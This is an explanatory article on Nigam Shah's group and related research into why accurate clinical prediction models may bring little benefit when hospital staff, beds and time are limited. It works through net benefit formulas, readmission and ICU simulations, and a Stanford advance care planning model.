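# Nigam Shah's work on capacity constraints and the net benefit of predictive models in healthcare

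## Why can an accurate predictive model bring patients no benefit?

Nigam Shah is a professor of medicine and of biomedical data science at Stanford University and the chief data scientist of Stanford Health Care, the university's hospital system. With Kenneth Jung and other Stanford colleagues, he studies how much good a predictive model does when a hospital has limited staff, beds and time to act on its output. Such a model is software that estimates a patient's probability of having a condition or experiencing an event, such as death within 12 months. Most of the group's results come from calculation and computer simulation rather than from following patients.

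Shah studied medicine in India and earned his doctorate at Penn State, according to the Shah Lab website. He became Stanford Health Care's first chief data scientist in March 2022, hired to bring AI into patient care, research and administration. He thought there had been "more talk about using AI than actual implementation" until then, Armitage reported in *Stanford Health Care appoints inaugural chief data scientist* (2022). The central study in this work is *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (2020), by Jung, Kashyap and colleagues. Shah conceived and drafted it with Jung, who worked with him at Stanford's center for biomedical informatics and wrote the simulation code. The study concerns a model that identifies hospital patients for advance care planning (ACP), which means eliciting and recording what care a patient would want if seriously ill.

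### Good scores, few results

Jung and colleagues pointed out that researchers had built models to predict heart failure, deterioration and death in hospital, but relatively few had led to lower costs, fewer of the predicted events or better access to care. In Stanford HAI's *How Do We Ensure that Healthcare AI is Useful?* (2022), Shah more bluntly described a worry that researchers are "building models left and right and nothing's getting deployed."

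The models usually score well on the measure researchers report most often, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Machine learning models for the early detection of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, frequently score between about 0.81 and 0.99, according to a 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection in intensive care*. Few of the studies it covers tested a model in a real clinical workflow or measured its effect on patients. Another 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, found 37 studies with some assessment of clinical utility, but most studies did not link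 the model's thresholds to a particular bedside decision, such as calling a senior doctor or changing organ support.

This evidence shows only that researchers seldom check whether a model helps patients, not that they have checked and found no benefit. Scarce capacity is also just one possible reason a model changes nothing. Perhaps nobody agreed on what to do with the prediction, or the treatment does not work very well. Jung and colleagues attribute the lack of impact only "in part" to how researchers evaluate models.

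### The model, the policy and the intervention

Shah set out his explanation with Arnold Milstein and Steven Bagley in *Making Machine Learning Models Clinically Useful*, a short 2019 opinion piece in JAMA. A commenter on the forum of OHDSI, a network of health-data researchers, summarized the argument as a need to consider the model's performance, the potential net benefit of acting on its predictions, and the number of actions the health system has the capacity to take. On this view, a hospital cannot tell from a high AUROC alone whether a model is worth having.

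Stanford HAI described a fuller version of this account that Shah had developed by 2022. In it, a model's usefulness depends on the model and its output, the policy and capacity to act on that output, and the properties of the intervention. The model has to predict well, treat groups of patients fairly and be reliable for the local population. The hospital needs a rule about when to intervene, a person responsible for doing it, and enough staff and materials. The intervention has to do more good than harm.

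A model's effect on patients depends partly on how a clinic acts on its predictions. Shah gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. Suppose it is equally accurate for every racial and ethnic group. A clinic could double-book the appointments of patients likely to miss them, or it could offer those patients transport. The predictions are the same in both cases, but the effects on patients may be very different, and no measure of the model's accuracy would show the difference.

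Shah's example of a model that meets every condition is the standard equation for the risk of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease. It uses nine main items, including age, cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking history, to estimate the probability of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Doctors regard it as a good predictor. Most institutions have a standard policy on the risk level at which to prescribe a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. Most people benefit from statins, though some cannot tolerate the side effects. Capacity is hardly an issue because statins are widely available, so doctors can write twice as many prescriptions if the equation flags twice as many patients.

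Advance care planning is harder to scale up than prescribing because it takes long conversations with patients and families. As an illustration, Shah described the workflow (the sequence of steps from prediction to completed intervention) as involving "let's say, 21 steps, three human beings, and seven handoffs" over 48 hours.

Other interventions share the problem. *Designing Clinically Useful AI* (Parsa, Keyes and colleagues, 2026), which Shah co-wrote, discusses hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle that doctors often miss. AI tools can detect it from an electrocardiogram with an AUROC above 0.95, but confirming the diagnosis takes imaging and specialist cardiologists, and many health systems are short of both. A family doctor interviewed for a 2026 study, *Risk prediction tools in multiple long-term conditions management*, called a prediction "another burden" for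 a practice that has no capacity to respond.

### What the AUROC leaves out

The AUROC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. It doesn't account for the benefit of a correct flag or the harm of a wrong one, so it would be the same whether a wrong flag led to a leaflet or to major surgery.

The AUROC does not depend on the size of the predicted probabilities. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, ask readers to imagine dividing every prediction of a prostate cancer model by ten. The AUROC stays the same because the ranking does, but a man whose risk is 40% would be told it is 4% and might well decline a biopsy he needs.

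Shah's group wrote in *The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models* (2023), a survey of AI models built on medical records, that accuracy metrics "assume infinite capacity to act on a model's predictions." A nursing team may have time for only a handful of flagged patients a day, so the benefit depends on how accurate the model is for that handful.

In an invented example, ten of 100 patients have the condition, but the team can see only five patients.

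- Model A puts five of the sick patients at the very top of its list. The other five come below 36 of the 90 healthy patients.
- Model B puts 18 healthy patients at the top, then all ten sick patients, then everyone else.

Both models have an AUROC of exactly 0.8, but all five of the team's visits go to sick patients with model A and none do with model B.

### When acting is worth it

To bring costs and benefits in, analysts begin with what can happen to a patient. The hospital picks a risk threshold, the predicted probability above which the model flags a patient for action. Every patient then falls into one of four groups:

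- True positive: the model rightly flags the patient.
- False positive: the model wrongly flags the patient.
- True negative: the model rightly leaves the patient unflagged.
- False negative: the model wrongly leaves the patient unflagged.

The analyst gives each of the four possible outcomes a utility, a value in dollars, quality-adjusted life or some other unit. Jung and colleagues point out that only two differences between these utilities matter. One is the gain from acting on a patient who has the condition (the utility of a true positive minus that of a false negative). The other is the harm of acting on a patient who does not (the utility of a true negative minus that of a false positive).

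Now consider a patient whose probability of having the condition is p. If the hospital acts, there is a chance p of the gain and a chance 1 − p of the harm. Acting is worthwhile on average when

p × gain > (1 − p) × harm

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (gain + harm) > harm, so the break-even threshold is

p* = harm / (gain + harm)

With a gain of 9 and a harm of 1, p* is 1/10, or 10%. At that risk, the expected gain (0.1 × 9) and the expected harm (0.9 × 1) are both 0.9, so it makes no difference on average whether the hospital acts. Acting produces an expected net gain of 1 unit (1.8 − 0.8) at a risk of 20% and an expected net loss of half a unit at 5%.

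An example from Vickers and colleagues shows where a risk threshold might come from. Suppose that a drug prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes an equally bad side effect in 1% of the people who take it. For every 100 people who were going to have a heart attack, it prevents ten and injures one, a gain of 9. For every 100 who were not, it injures one, a harm of 1. Doctors should therefore prescribe it to patients whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the gain would be 19 and the threshold would fall to 5%. The right threshold depends on the treatment and on how people value its effects, so a hospital cannot derive it from the model.

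### The standard net benefit formula

The threshold settles what to do for one patient. To judge a model over a whole population, analysts commonly use the net benefit formula from Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006):

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p*/(1 − p*)

Here n is the number of patients, p* is the threshold, and TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives when the model flags everyone above the threshold. TP/n is the share of all patients whom the model flags correctly, and FP/n is the share whom it flags incorrectly. The last factor is the odds at the threshold, which equal harm divided by gain and determine how much each false positive counts against a true positive. At a threshold of 10% the odds are 1 to 9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive. Net benefit is in units of true positives. Vickers and colleagues explain that a net benefit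 of 0.07 is equivalent to finding seven sick patients in every 100 with no unnecessary interventions.

A model has to beat two policies that need no model. Treating nobody produces no true or false positives, so its net benefit is always zero. Treating everybody catches every case but also treats every healthy patient, so its net benefit is the prevalence (the share of patients who have the condition) minus the healthy share times the odds.

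The guide by Vickers and colleagues supplies a hypothetical case to work through. Some men have a raised result on a blood test for prostate cancer, and 10% of them have the high-grade cancer that benefits from early treatment. A further test catches 40% of these cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. Among 1,000 men, then, it flags 40 of the 100 with high-grade cancer and 90 of the 900 without. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is 40/1,000 − (90/1,000) × 1/9 = 0.03. The same sum at other thresholds gives:

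| Risk threshold | Odds | Biopsy men the test flags | Biopsy everybody | Biopsy nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 to 49 | 0.038 | 0.082 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 0.018 | −0.125 | 0 |

For a man worried enough about cancer to accept a biopsy at a 2% risk, having the biopsy is better than relying on the test. At thresholds of 10% and 20%, the test is the best of the three options. The guide also includes a hypothetical predictive model with an AUROC of 0.79. At the 10% threshold, using this model is equivalent to sparing about 40 in every 100 men an unnecessary biopsy without missing any high-grade cancers. But when the threshold is below 2% or 3%, biopsying everyone is better than using the model.

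Vickers and Elkin recommended plotting net benefit over a range of thresholds, since doctors and patients weigh the harms differently. An advantage of this method is that analysts need only the data on which they tested the model and a reasonable range of thresholds. A contributor to the *A thoughtful perspective piece on how to improving the clinical utility* thread noted that the field lacks standard ways of getting that range from patients and doctors. According to Vickers and colleagues, a common mistake is to choose whichever threshold makes the model look best instead.

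Anyone who uses the formula in this form also assumes that staff can serve every flagged patient. In the prostate example, all 40 true positives count in full, as if urologists will see all 130 flagged men. If the clinic has room for only 65 and takes them in no particular order, it will find about 20 of the cancers and perform about 45 unnecessary biopsies, and the net benefit at the 10% threshold will fall from 0.03 to 0.015. The test is as accurate as before, but the 20 or so men with cancer whom it flagged and nobody saw are no better off than if it had missed them. With statins the assumption is mostly harmless. With biopsies, specialist appointments or long conversations about the end of life, the realized net benefit, meaning what the hospital can achieve with the resources it has, may be far below the formula's figure.

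## How do intervention costs and limited capacity enter the calculation?

Acting on a model's flag costs money whether or not the flag is right. *The number needed to benefit* (Liu, Bates and colleagues, 2019), which Shah co-wrote, proposes a simple way to estimate how much work a hospital must do for each patient it helps. The number needed to benefit combines the number needed to screen, which is how many patients the model flags for every true positive, with the number needed to treat, which is how many true positives staff must treat for one of them to benefit.

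Suppose a model flags patients who may return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, and a nurse follows up each of them. If a quarter of the flagged patients would return without follow-up, the number needed to screen is 4. If follow-up prevents one in ten of those readmissions, the number needed to treat is 10, and the nurse has to follow up 4 × 10 = 40 patients to prevent one readmission. At $150 a patient, that comes to $6,000, so the hospital saves money if a readmission costs more than $6,000. If half of the flagged patients would return, the nurse would have to follow up only 20 patients. Preventing one in five readmissions instead of one in ten would have the same effect, and improving the follow-up program may well be easier than improving the model.

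This calculation can easily count false positives twice, because researchers often work out the number needed to treat for everyone who gets the intervention. *Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility* (2026), for example, considers offering help to the 5%, 10% or 20% of patients at highest risk, and assumes that it lowers their risk of readmission by a fifth. In a group where a quarter would be readmitted, the help prevents five readmissions per 100 patients, so the number needed to treat is 20. That 20 already includes the patients who would not have been readmitted, and multiplying it by four to account for them would make the program look four times worse than it is.

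The number needed to benefit also leaves out the cost of getting a model running. In *Estimate the hidden deployment cost of predictive models to improve patient care*, Morse, Bagley and Shah (2020) called this cost "an underappreciated barrier to success" and proposed three criteria for estimating it early. A hospital has to obtain the data the model needs, fit the predictions into existing routines and get staff to change how they work. Much of this cost comes before the model helps anyone, and it doesn't shrink if the model flags few patients. A $200,000 set-up adds $400 to the cost of each good outcome if there are 500, but $4,000 if there are 50.

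### A less accurate model that saved more money

In *Improving hospital readmission prediction using individualized utility analysis* (2021), Ko, Chen and colleagues, with Shah as senior author, tested whether costs would change the choice of model. They used insurance claims for 513,495 inpatients to compare models for deciding who should get help to avoid readmission. They measured utility as the estimated dollar reduction in a patient's costs over 90 days, after allowing for the price of the intervention.

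The models ranked differently by AUROC than by estimated utility. A model trained to predict readmission had an AUROC of 0.76 and an estimated utility of $104 per patient. A model trained to predict costs was much worse at identifying patients who would return, with an AUROC of 0.62, but its estimated utility was about $176 per patient. A hybrid of the two came close to the better model on each measure. Which model had the highest utility depended on the assumed cost and effectiveness of the intervention.

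Ranking patients by risk can give a different order from ranking them by expected savings. In a hypothetical example, one patient has a 30% chance of a readmission costing $8,000, and another has a 15% chance of one costing $40,000. If an intervention prevents 10% of readmissions, it saves an average of $240 for the first patient and $600 for the second. If it costs $300 per patient, the hospital should provide it only to the second patient, even though that patient is less likely to be readmitted.

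Costs are an imperfect stand-in for health, though. Someone who gets less care than they need will have low costs, and a model trained on costs may rank them near the bottom. Ko and colleagues estimated the savings from past claims and did not test an intervention.

### When the beds run out

All of these sums allow staff to act on as many flags as they like. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, provided formulae for realized net benefit. The basic change to the standard formula is to count only the flagged patients who get the resource:

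realized net benefit = TP served/n − (FP served/n) × p*/(1 − p*)

As before, n counts all the patients, served or not.

Take 20 patients on a ward and a model that flags those with at least a 20% risk of needing intensive care. It flags six, four of them rightly. The odds at this threshold are 1 to 4. With a bed for everyone, the net benefit is 4/20 − (2/20) × 1/4 = 0.175. If there are only three beds, the result depends on who gets them:

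| Who gets a bed | True positives served | False positives served | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six flagged patients | 4 | 2 | 0.175 |
| Three of the six, at random | 2 on average | 1 on average | 0.0875 on average |
| The three highest-ranked, if all are true cases | 3 | 0 | 0.15 |

Filling the three beds at random halves the net benefit, as in the biopsy example, while filling them from the top of the list loses only about a seventh of it. But if both false positives are among the top three, the realized net benefit is 1/20 − (2/20) × 1/4 = 0.025. The order of the six flagged patients therefore matters a great deal with three beds, although it would make no difference with six.

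Singh and colleagues worked through four case studies of a hypothetical model for admitting patients to intensive care. They call a limit of three beds an absolute constraint, because nobody else can be admitted once the beds are full. Under a relative constraint, the hospital can convert surgical beds into intensive care beds for patients at very high risk. This recovers some of the lost benefit, but the penalty for false positives is higher because converting a bed may mean postponing an operation. The hospital should therefore be surer that a patient needs intensive care before converting a bed.

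Suppose the hospital will convert a surgical bed only for someone whose risk is above 40%, which is odds of 2 to 3. The three top-ranked patients, all true cases, are already in intensive care. The next two are both above 40%, and one of them is a true case. If that patient gains as much from a converted bed as from an ordinary one, converting two beds adds 1/20 − (1/20) × 2/3, or about 0.017, and raises the realized net benefit from 0.15 to about 0.167. If neither patient needed intensive care, converting the beds would lower the net benefit from 0.15 to about 0.083.

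Singh and colleagues found that the best way to allocate beds changes with the constraint. A hospital can do the calculation before using the model to guide care. They suggest that if the loss looks large, the hospital can drop the plan or look for a workaround, such as converting beds.

### A clinician with eight slots a day

A snapshot of one ward leaves out patients' arrivals and departures, which Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel (2021) included in *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*. They work at UCLA, independently of Shah's group, and used records of 19,331 surgical admissions to the university's main hospital in 2017 and 2018. In 969 cases (5.0%), the patient came back through the emergency department within 30 days and went on to another part of the hospital.

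The simulation follows these admissions day by day. On each working day, a clinician visits up to eight patients, choosing those with the highest predicted risk among the available patients not yet seen. Patients who go home before they are chosen do not get a visit. Mišić and colleagues assumed that a visit takes an hour, costs $75 in pay (with 25% more for a full-time post) and prevents 10% of the readmissions that would otherwise follow.

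Two of the four models compared, HOSPITAL and LACE, are widely used scores that need the patient's length of stay, so a clinician can use them only on the day of discharge. The other two are regression models that give a prediction as soon as surgery is over. Only one of them uses laboratory results.

| Model | AUROC | Net benefit at a 10% threshold | Future readmissions among patients seen, Mondays only | The same, Monday to Friday | Simulated net savings, Mondays only | The same, Monday to Friday |
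|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOSPITAL | 0.717 | 0.0049 | 86 | 437 | $52,640 | $181,330 |
| LACE | 0.737 | 0.0050 | 91 | 456 | $59,490 | $208,090 |
| Regression without lab results | 0.728 | 0.0053 | 155 | 502 | $150,600 | $272,800 |
| Regression with lab results | 0.854 | 0.0181 | 258 | 672 | $301,990 | $523,850 |

HOSPITAL, LACE and the regression without lab results have nearly the same AUROC and standard net benefit. But with a Monday clinic, a clinician using the regression reaches 155 patients who would have returned to the hospital, compared with 86 using HOSPITAL and 91 using LACE. The regression lets the clinician choose from all surgical patients in the hospital. HOSPITAL and LACE limit the choice to patients leaving that day, so some slots go to people at low risk.

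A more accurate model helps most when the clinician has the least time. The regression with lab results finds three times as many future readmissions as HOSPITAL when the clinician works only on Mondays, but about one and a half times as many when the clinician works five days a week. If the clinician could see every patient after surgery, the choice of model would not affect outcomes, according to *Beyond predictive metrics*, the UCLA team's account of the study for a wider audience.

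A Monday clinician guided by the best model sees about 34 patients for each readmission prevented (the number needed to benefit), compared with about 98 using HOSPITAL. A weak model can still be useful. *Operational effectiveness of AI assisted targeted intervention system design in healthcare* (2026), an essay on reminders for patients with diabetes, argues that even a modestly informative ranking can guide decisions when capacity is limited. The UCLA figures support this, since about 10% of the patients the clinician saw using HOSPITAL would have been readmitted, twice the rate among all admissions.

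Adding capacity brings diminishing returns because the clinician sees the riskiest patients first. With the best model, going from two days a week to five adds about 2,500 visits, but only 249 of them are with patients who would be readmitted. That is about one in ten, compared with three in ten at the Monday clinic.

Mišić and colleagues also argue against using a fixed risk threshold in this setting. Suppose a clinician can see three patients a day, and six patients are above the threshold on Monday and none on Tuesday. Average demand matches capacity, but the clinician turns three patients away on Monday and sits idle on Tuesday. They say it makes more sense to rank the patients present each day and fill the available slots.

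This advice depends on the consequences of a false positive. In the UCLA simulation, the clinician is paid the same regardless of how many patients turn up, so using a spare hour on a low-risk patient adds no cost. But most of the harm from an unnecessary biopsy falls on the patient, and a urologist's spare time doesn't reduce it, so the hospital should keep the threshold even if some slots go unused.

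### Uncertain effects, queues and delays

The simulated savings depend heavily on the assumption that a visit prevents 10% of readmissions. With a Monday clinic, the best model breaks even at about 2%, while HOSPITAL and LACE break even at 5.5% to 6%. At 5%, both scores lose money on every schedule that Mišić and colleagues tried. Lower effectiveness also changes the best schedule. On their cost figures, a clinician using the best model at 5% effectiveness would save about $162,000 by working two days a week but only about $35,000 by working five.

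The UCLA team considered a 10% reduction in readmissions conservative, because an earlier meta-analysis had found that prevention programs reduced them by 18% on average. But that average covers other populations and many kinds of program. The team had not yet tried a program on patients, and the hospital had no clinic like the simulated one. The readmission costs were national averages, not specific to surgery, and the team left out the cost of acquiring data and setting up the algorithm. For a Monday clinic using HOSPITAL, a set-up cost of $53,000 would exceed two years of savings.

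The simulation also assumes that a visit has the same 10% chance of preventing a readmission for every patient who would otherwise have one. Under that assumption, the patients at highest risk always benefit most from a visit, but this may not hold in practice. If a visit prevents 5% of readmissions among patients with a 40% risk and 20% among patients with a 20% risk, then 100 visits prevent two readmissions in the higher-risk group and four in the lower-risk group. A clinician who saw patients in order of risk would then start with those who benefit less.

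Waiting is harder to capture in a formula. Thokala, Duarte and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Resource Constraints in Health Economic Evaluations*, distinguish resources that a hospital uses up, such as test reagents, from those that a patient occupies for a while, such as beds and nurses. If intensive care patients stay three days on average, three beds can take only about one new patient a day, and a ward that flags two a day will soon have a queue.

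The realized net benefit formula counts a flagged patient as either served or not served. A patient who gets a bed two days late falls between the two, and may be sicker by then. A hospital could avoid the delay by paying for care elsewhere, which would raise its costs but cost the patient little. Thokala and colleagues note that economic evaluations usually assume that staff and equipment are available immediately. Of the official guidelines for such evaluations that they reviewed from six countries, only those of the United Kingdom, France and Canada explicitly dealt with resource constraints.

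Hospitals may also move staff or beds from one service to another to meet the demand a model creates. The patients who lose those staff or beds may not be among the n patients in the calculation. For example, moving a nurse from a diabetes clinic to follow up surgical patients could make the surgical model look better while patients with diabetes wait longer.

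## How much benefit did limited capacity remove in the advance care planning study?

Jung and colleagues estimated that a plausible mix of capacity limits would remove about a third of the benefit of using a model to choose hospital patients for advance care planning (ACP). Most of that loss came from patients going home before anyone could finish the conversation, and little came from the limit on how many conversations staff could hold in a day. These results come from a simulation, and no patient in the study received ACP because of the model.

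### The model and the nurse

The model estimates the probability that a patient will die within 12 months of admission. Jung and colleagues built it from 97,683 admissions to Stanford Hospital between 2010 and 2017. Its inputs are the patient's age, sex, and counts of diagnoses, drug orders and visits over the previous year.

The model predicts death as a stand-in for whether ACP is appropriate. To check how well it identifies patients for whom ACP is appropriate, an experienced nurse in palliative care (care that aims to relieve the burdens of serious illness) reviewed the charts of new general medicine patients over two months in 2019. The nurse reviewed them in random order, without seeing the model's output, and said whether it would be a surprise if each patient died within 12 months. Patients whose death would not be a surprise counted as appropriate for ACP, because Stanford's doctors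 already relied on this kind of judgment when deciding whether to call in palliative care.

The nurse reviewed 191 charts, and the team could match 178 of them to length-of-stay records. The nurse answered "no" for 52 of the 178 (29.2%). Measured against this one nurse's answers rather than actual deaths, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.92).

### Putting dollars on the four outcomes

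The utilities are health spending, so they are all negative. The main source is a randomized trial by Gade, Venohr and colleagues (2008), *Impact of an Inpatient Palliative Care Team*, which compared visits from a palliative care team with usual care for 517 seriously ill hospital patients. In the six months after discharge, care cost an average of $21,252 for patients who had usual care and $14,486 for those who saw the team. The consultation cost $1,911, which leaves a net saving of $4,855 per patient. The data are from 2002 and 2003, so Jung and colleagues multiplied the costs by about 1.745 to allow for medical inflation.

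| Outcome | Utility | Source |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | −$28,613 | Cost of a false negative less the trial's net saving |
| False negative | −$37,085 | Usual care in the trial |
| False positive | −$14,970 | Cost of a true negative plus $3,324 for the consultation |
| True negative | −$11,646 | Average yearly health spending per person in the US |

The gain from acting on a patient who needs advance care planning (ACP) is $8,472, and the harm of acting on one who does not is $3,324. The break-even probability that ACP is appropriate is 3,324 / (8,472 + 3,324), or about 28%. A hospital could not use 28% as the model's threshold because the model outputs the probability of death, so the simulation tried every threshold and kept the best one.

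The journal article and the July 2020 preprint have the same utilities and main results but differ on a few details, such as the patients' median age (59.6 in the article, 61 in the preprint). In the preprint, Jung and colleagues also described the $11,646 as half the yearly spending of people in poor health. Which description is right doesn't affect the results, because the same amount is part of the cost of a false positive and cancels out in the subtraction.

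Based on the paper's values, offering ACP to everybody without capacity limits saves only about $120 per admission compared with offering it to nobody (0.292 × $8,472 − 0.708 × $3,324). The difference is small because 29.2% is so close to the break-even point. If the nurse had answered "no" for two fewer patients, treating everybody would have lost money. With the model, spending in the best case is $17,701 per admission, about $1,370 less than with no ACP. A perfect model would save about $2,470, so the model's errors lose about 45% of the possible benefit.

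### What each limit took away

Jung and colleagues simulated 5,000 days. For each day, they drew the number of admissions from the hospital's actual pattern, which averaged 9.4 a day, and picked that many patients at random from the 178. In the best case, every flagged patient gets ACP, including the false positives. The team then added capacity limits that turned some true positives into false negatives, and measured how much of the best-case benefit remained.

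| Limit | Share of best-case benefit kept |
|---|---|
| One ACP a day | Just under 50% |
| Five ACPs a day | Nearly all |
| ACP takes one day on average | 92% |
| ACP takes two days on average | About 75% |
| ACP takes four days on average | 62.5% |
| 30% of patients unsuitable for non-clinical reasons | Just under 75% |
| Combined: 10% unsuitable, three ACPs a day, two days on average | About 65% |
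| Combined, with outpatient follow-up reaching half of those missed | 76% |
| Combined, with outpatient follow-up reaching all of those missed | 90.5% |

Extra slots soon stop helping because there are few patients to fill them. On an average day, ACP is appropriate for 2.7 patients (9.4 × 29.2%), and the model misses some of them.

Early discharge matters more, because patients leave within three days in 57% of hospital stays, while ACP may have to wait until the family can come in. The simulation drew the time each ACP would take from an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and a few are very long. If the average is two days, a patient who stays one day has a 39% chance of completing ACP, and one who stays three days has a 78% chance. The 39% may be too high, since a meeting that depends on relatives' schedules can rarely happen on the first day.

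The non-clinical reasons include a patient having already declined these conversations. The reported figure looks slightly high. Losing 30% of the true positives removes 30% of the gain but none of the harm from false positives, so no more than 70% of the net benefit should remain. The difference may come from how the team smoothed its results across thresholds.

The combined loss can be roughly split using the table. Having 10% of patients unsuitable leaves about 90% of the benefit, and a two-day average leaves about 75% of that, or 68%. The simulated result was 65%, so the limit of three ACPs a day accounts for only about three percentage points. The daily limit seriously reduced the benefit only when staff could manage one or perhaps two conversations a day.

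### One more slot or a call after discharge

Jung and colleagues compared adding one inpatient slot a day with setting up an outpatient service to follow up missed patients. They chose these changes because a hospital can't do much about patients who refuse and would not prolong a stay just to finish ACP. At every starting capacity, an outpatient service that reached half of the missed patients saved more than the extra slot. An extra slot helps only on days when true positives outnumber slots, and it does nothing for patients who go home too soon, while outpatient follow-up can reach patients missed for either reason.

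The researchers concluded that a hospital with limited resources would probably do more good with the outpatient service. The simulation alone doesn't establish this, because they didn't compare the costs of the two options, which they expected to differ significantly. Using the paper's values, raising the share of the benefit that remains under limited capacity from 65% to 76% is worth about $150 per admission, or $1,400 a day. If setting up and running the outpatient service cost more than that, excluding the consultations, the hospital would be better off without it. They also assumed that a conversation after discharge saves as much as one in the hospital.

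### Who takes up the slots?

The daily limit in the simulation applies only to true positives. False positives add to costs but never use up a slot. In a real hospital, staff cannot tell the two apart in advance, and finding out takes time. *Building a presence*, a study of six health systems expanding palliative care, found that algorithms flagged many patients who declined the service or whom staff judged unsuitable after reading their charts.

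Suppose the model flags four patients in a day, two of them correctly, and the clinician has time for two consultations. The simulation counts the savings from both true positives and subtracts the cost of both false positives, for a net saving of $10,296, although that would take four consultations. A clinician who picked two of the four at random would see one true positive and one false positive on average, and save $5,148. In this case the simulation greatly understates the savings lost to limited capacity.

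With a single slot, the simulation instead understates the saving. It counts one true positive and still subtracts the cost of two false positives, which leaves $1,824. Picking a patient at random saves $2,574 on average, because no money is spent on patients who aren't seen. Raising the threshold in the simulation can limit this problem, because the model then wrongly flags fewer people. On balance, the simulation probably understates the loss from limited capacity, at least when staff choose patients at random. The difference would be smaller if staff worked down from the highest-risk patient.

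A separate graph in the paper does count false positives as work. Jung and colleagues noted that three slots would cover only 23.4% of admissions on a busy day, well short of the number that gives the greatest benefit. (On an average day, three slots would cover 32%.)

Another simplification exaggerates the loss. A true positive who gets no slot on the day of admission counts as missed for good, even if the patient stays another week and the next day's slots are unfilled. Jung and colleagues acknowledged that the simulations were too coarse to capture everything that happens in a ward.

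### How far to trust the dollar figures

Jung and colleagues listed the difficulty of estimating true costs as the first limitation of their analysis. They used spending because a trial had measured it, but said the real purpose of advance care planning is care that matches what the patient wants. They gave two answers to the concern that their dollar figures might be wrong.

First, they stated the results as fractions of the best case. These fractions stay the same if every utility is wrong by the same proportion, but not if the ratio of gain to harm is wrong. In the journal article, they also added a warning, missing from the preprint, that different utility values could change which limits matter most.

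The second test varied each of the four utilities by 10% in both directions. Spending per patient in the best case then ranged from about $15,800 to $19,300. Most of this spending would happen with or without ACP, so this fairly narrow range doesn't show how uncertain the benefit is. The benefit depends on small differences between large numbers, which are much less stable. If a false negative costs 10% less than assumed and a true positive costs 10% more, the gain falls from $8,472 to about $1,900. With the opposite errors, it rises to about $15,000. If the utilities used to calculate the harm also vary by 10%, the break-even threshold could be anywhere from 4% to 76%.

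The saving also comes from a single trial of a specialist palliative care team. Stanford planned for general medicine teams to offer ACP, a different and probably less intensive service. Other studies of palliative care consultations and costs give mixed results. *Cost savings associated with US hospital palliative care consultation programs* compared matched patients in eight hospitals and found savings of $1,696 per admission among those who went home alive. In *Direct Hospitalisation Costs of End-of-Life Cancer Care*, patients who had a consultation before dying in the hospital had lower daily costs but longer stays, and their total costs were not significantly different. Neither study randomized patients, and both measured costs during the hospital stay, while Gade and colleagues measured costs after it.

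The nurse's question is also a weak point. *Using the P-CaRES Tool to Identify Palliative Care Needs* found that the same question separated patients with a median survival of 79 days from those with a median of 1,598 days, so it identifies people who are near death, but this doesn't establish that they would benefit from ACP. In the advance care planning study, one nurse answered the question for all 178 patients, and simulating 5,000 days cannot correct any mistaken judgments.

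### Patients whose doctors would have asked anyway

The $1,370 saving is measured against a hospital where nobody gets advance care planning. Doctors already hold some of these conversations without a model, and a correct flag adds no benefit for a patient they would have spoken to anyway.

In *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, Taseen and Ethier (2021) compared four models that predict death within a year, using 22,034 admissions to two hospitals. They worked at the University of Sherbrooke in Quebec, independently of the Stanford group. To account for conversations that had already happened, they checked whether doctors had recorded a code status order, which specifies whether a patient wants resuscitation. They treated an order as a sign of at least a minimal conversation. Doctors had already written one in 69% of the 3,773 admissions in which the patient died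 within a year.

They then simulated alerts for the riskiest 10% of admissions, about six a day, and assumed that every alert led to an order. False positives counted toward the limit. The best model raised the share of these dying patients with an order by 10.7 percentage points, with 5.4 alerts for each additional patient. The weakest raised it by 5.4 points, with 10.9 alerts for each additional patient.

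Taseen and Ethier weighed the benefit against doctors' time based on what the doctors already did. The doctors had written orders for 2,599 patients who died within the year and 5,049 who did not, so Taseen and Ethier treated missing one dying patient as about as bad as holding 1.9 unnecessary discussions. With that weighting, only two of the four models did better than usual care. One of those two had an AUROC of 0.80, and a model that did worse than usual care had an AUROC of 0.79.

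The setting mattered more than the AUROC. The best model had an AUROC of 0.85 at both hospitals, but it took 4.4 alerts to identify each additional patient at one and 11.0 at the other, where doctors were already writing more orders. At the second hospital, only four of the weakest model's 456 alerts in a year would have identified a dying patient without an order. The Stanford simulation could not have shown this kind of difference, and its best case probably overstates what the model would add.

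### Does advance care planning work?

These calculations all assume that a completed conversation does some good. Morrison, Meier and Arnold (2021) disputed that in a JAMA opinion piece, *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* They relied on a 2018 review of 80 systematic reviews, covering about 1,600 original articles, which found no evidence that ACP influenced medical decisions at the end of life, made care more likely to match patients' goals, or improved patients' and families' ratings of their care. Morrison told KFF Health News that decades of research show ACP "doesn't work."

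Other specialists disagreed, and Rebecca Sudore, Susan Hickman and Anne Walling wrote a reply. In a later discussion on GeriPal, a podcast about geriatrics and palliative care, the two sides agreed on a good deal. *Evidence on the economic value of end-of-life and palliative care interventions*, a review of reviews, includes strong evidence that ACP or palliative care tends to reduce intensive care admissions and time spent in intensive care, but only weak evidence that ACP saves money overall.

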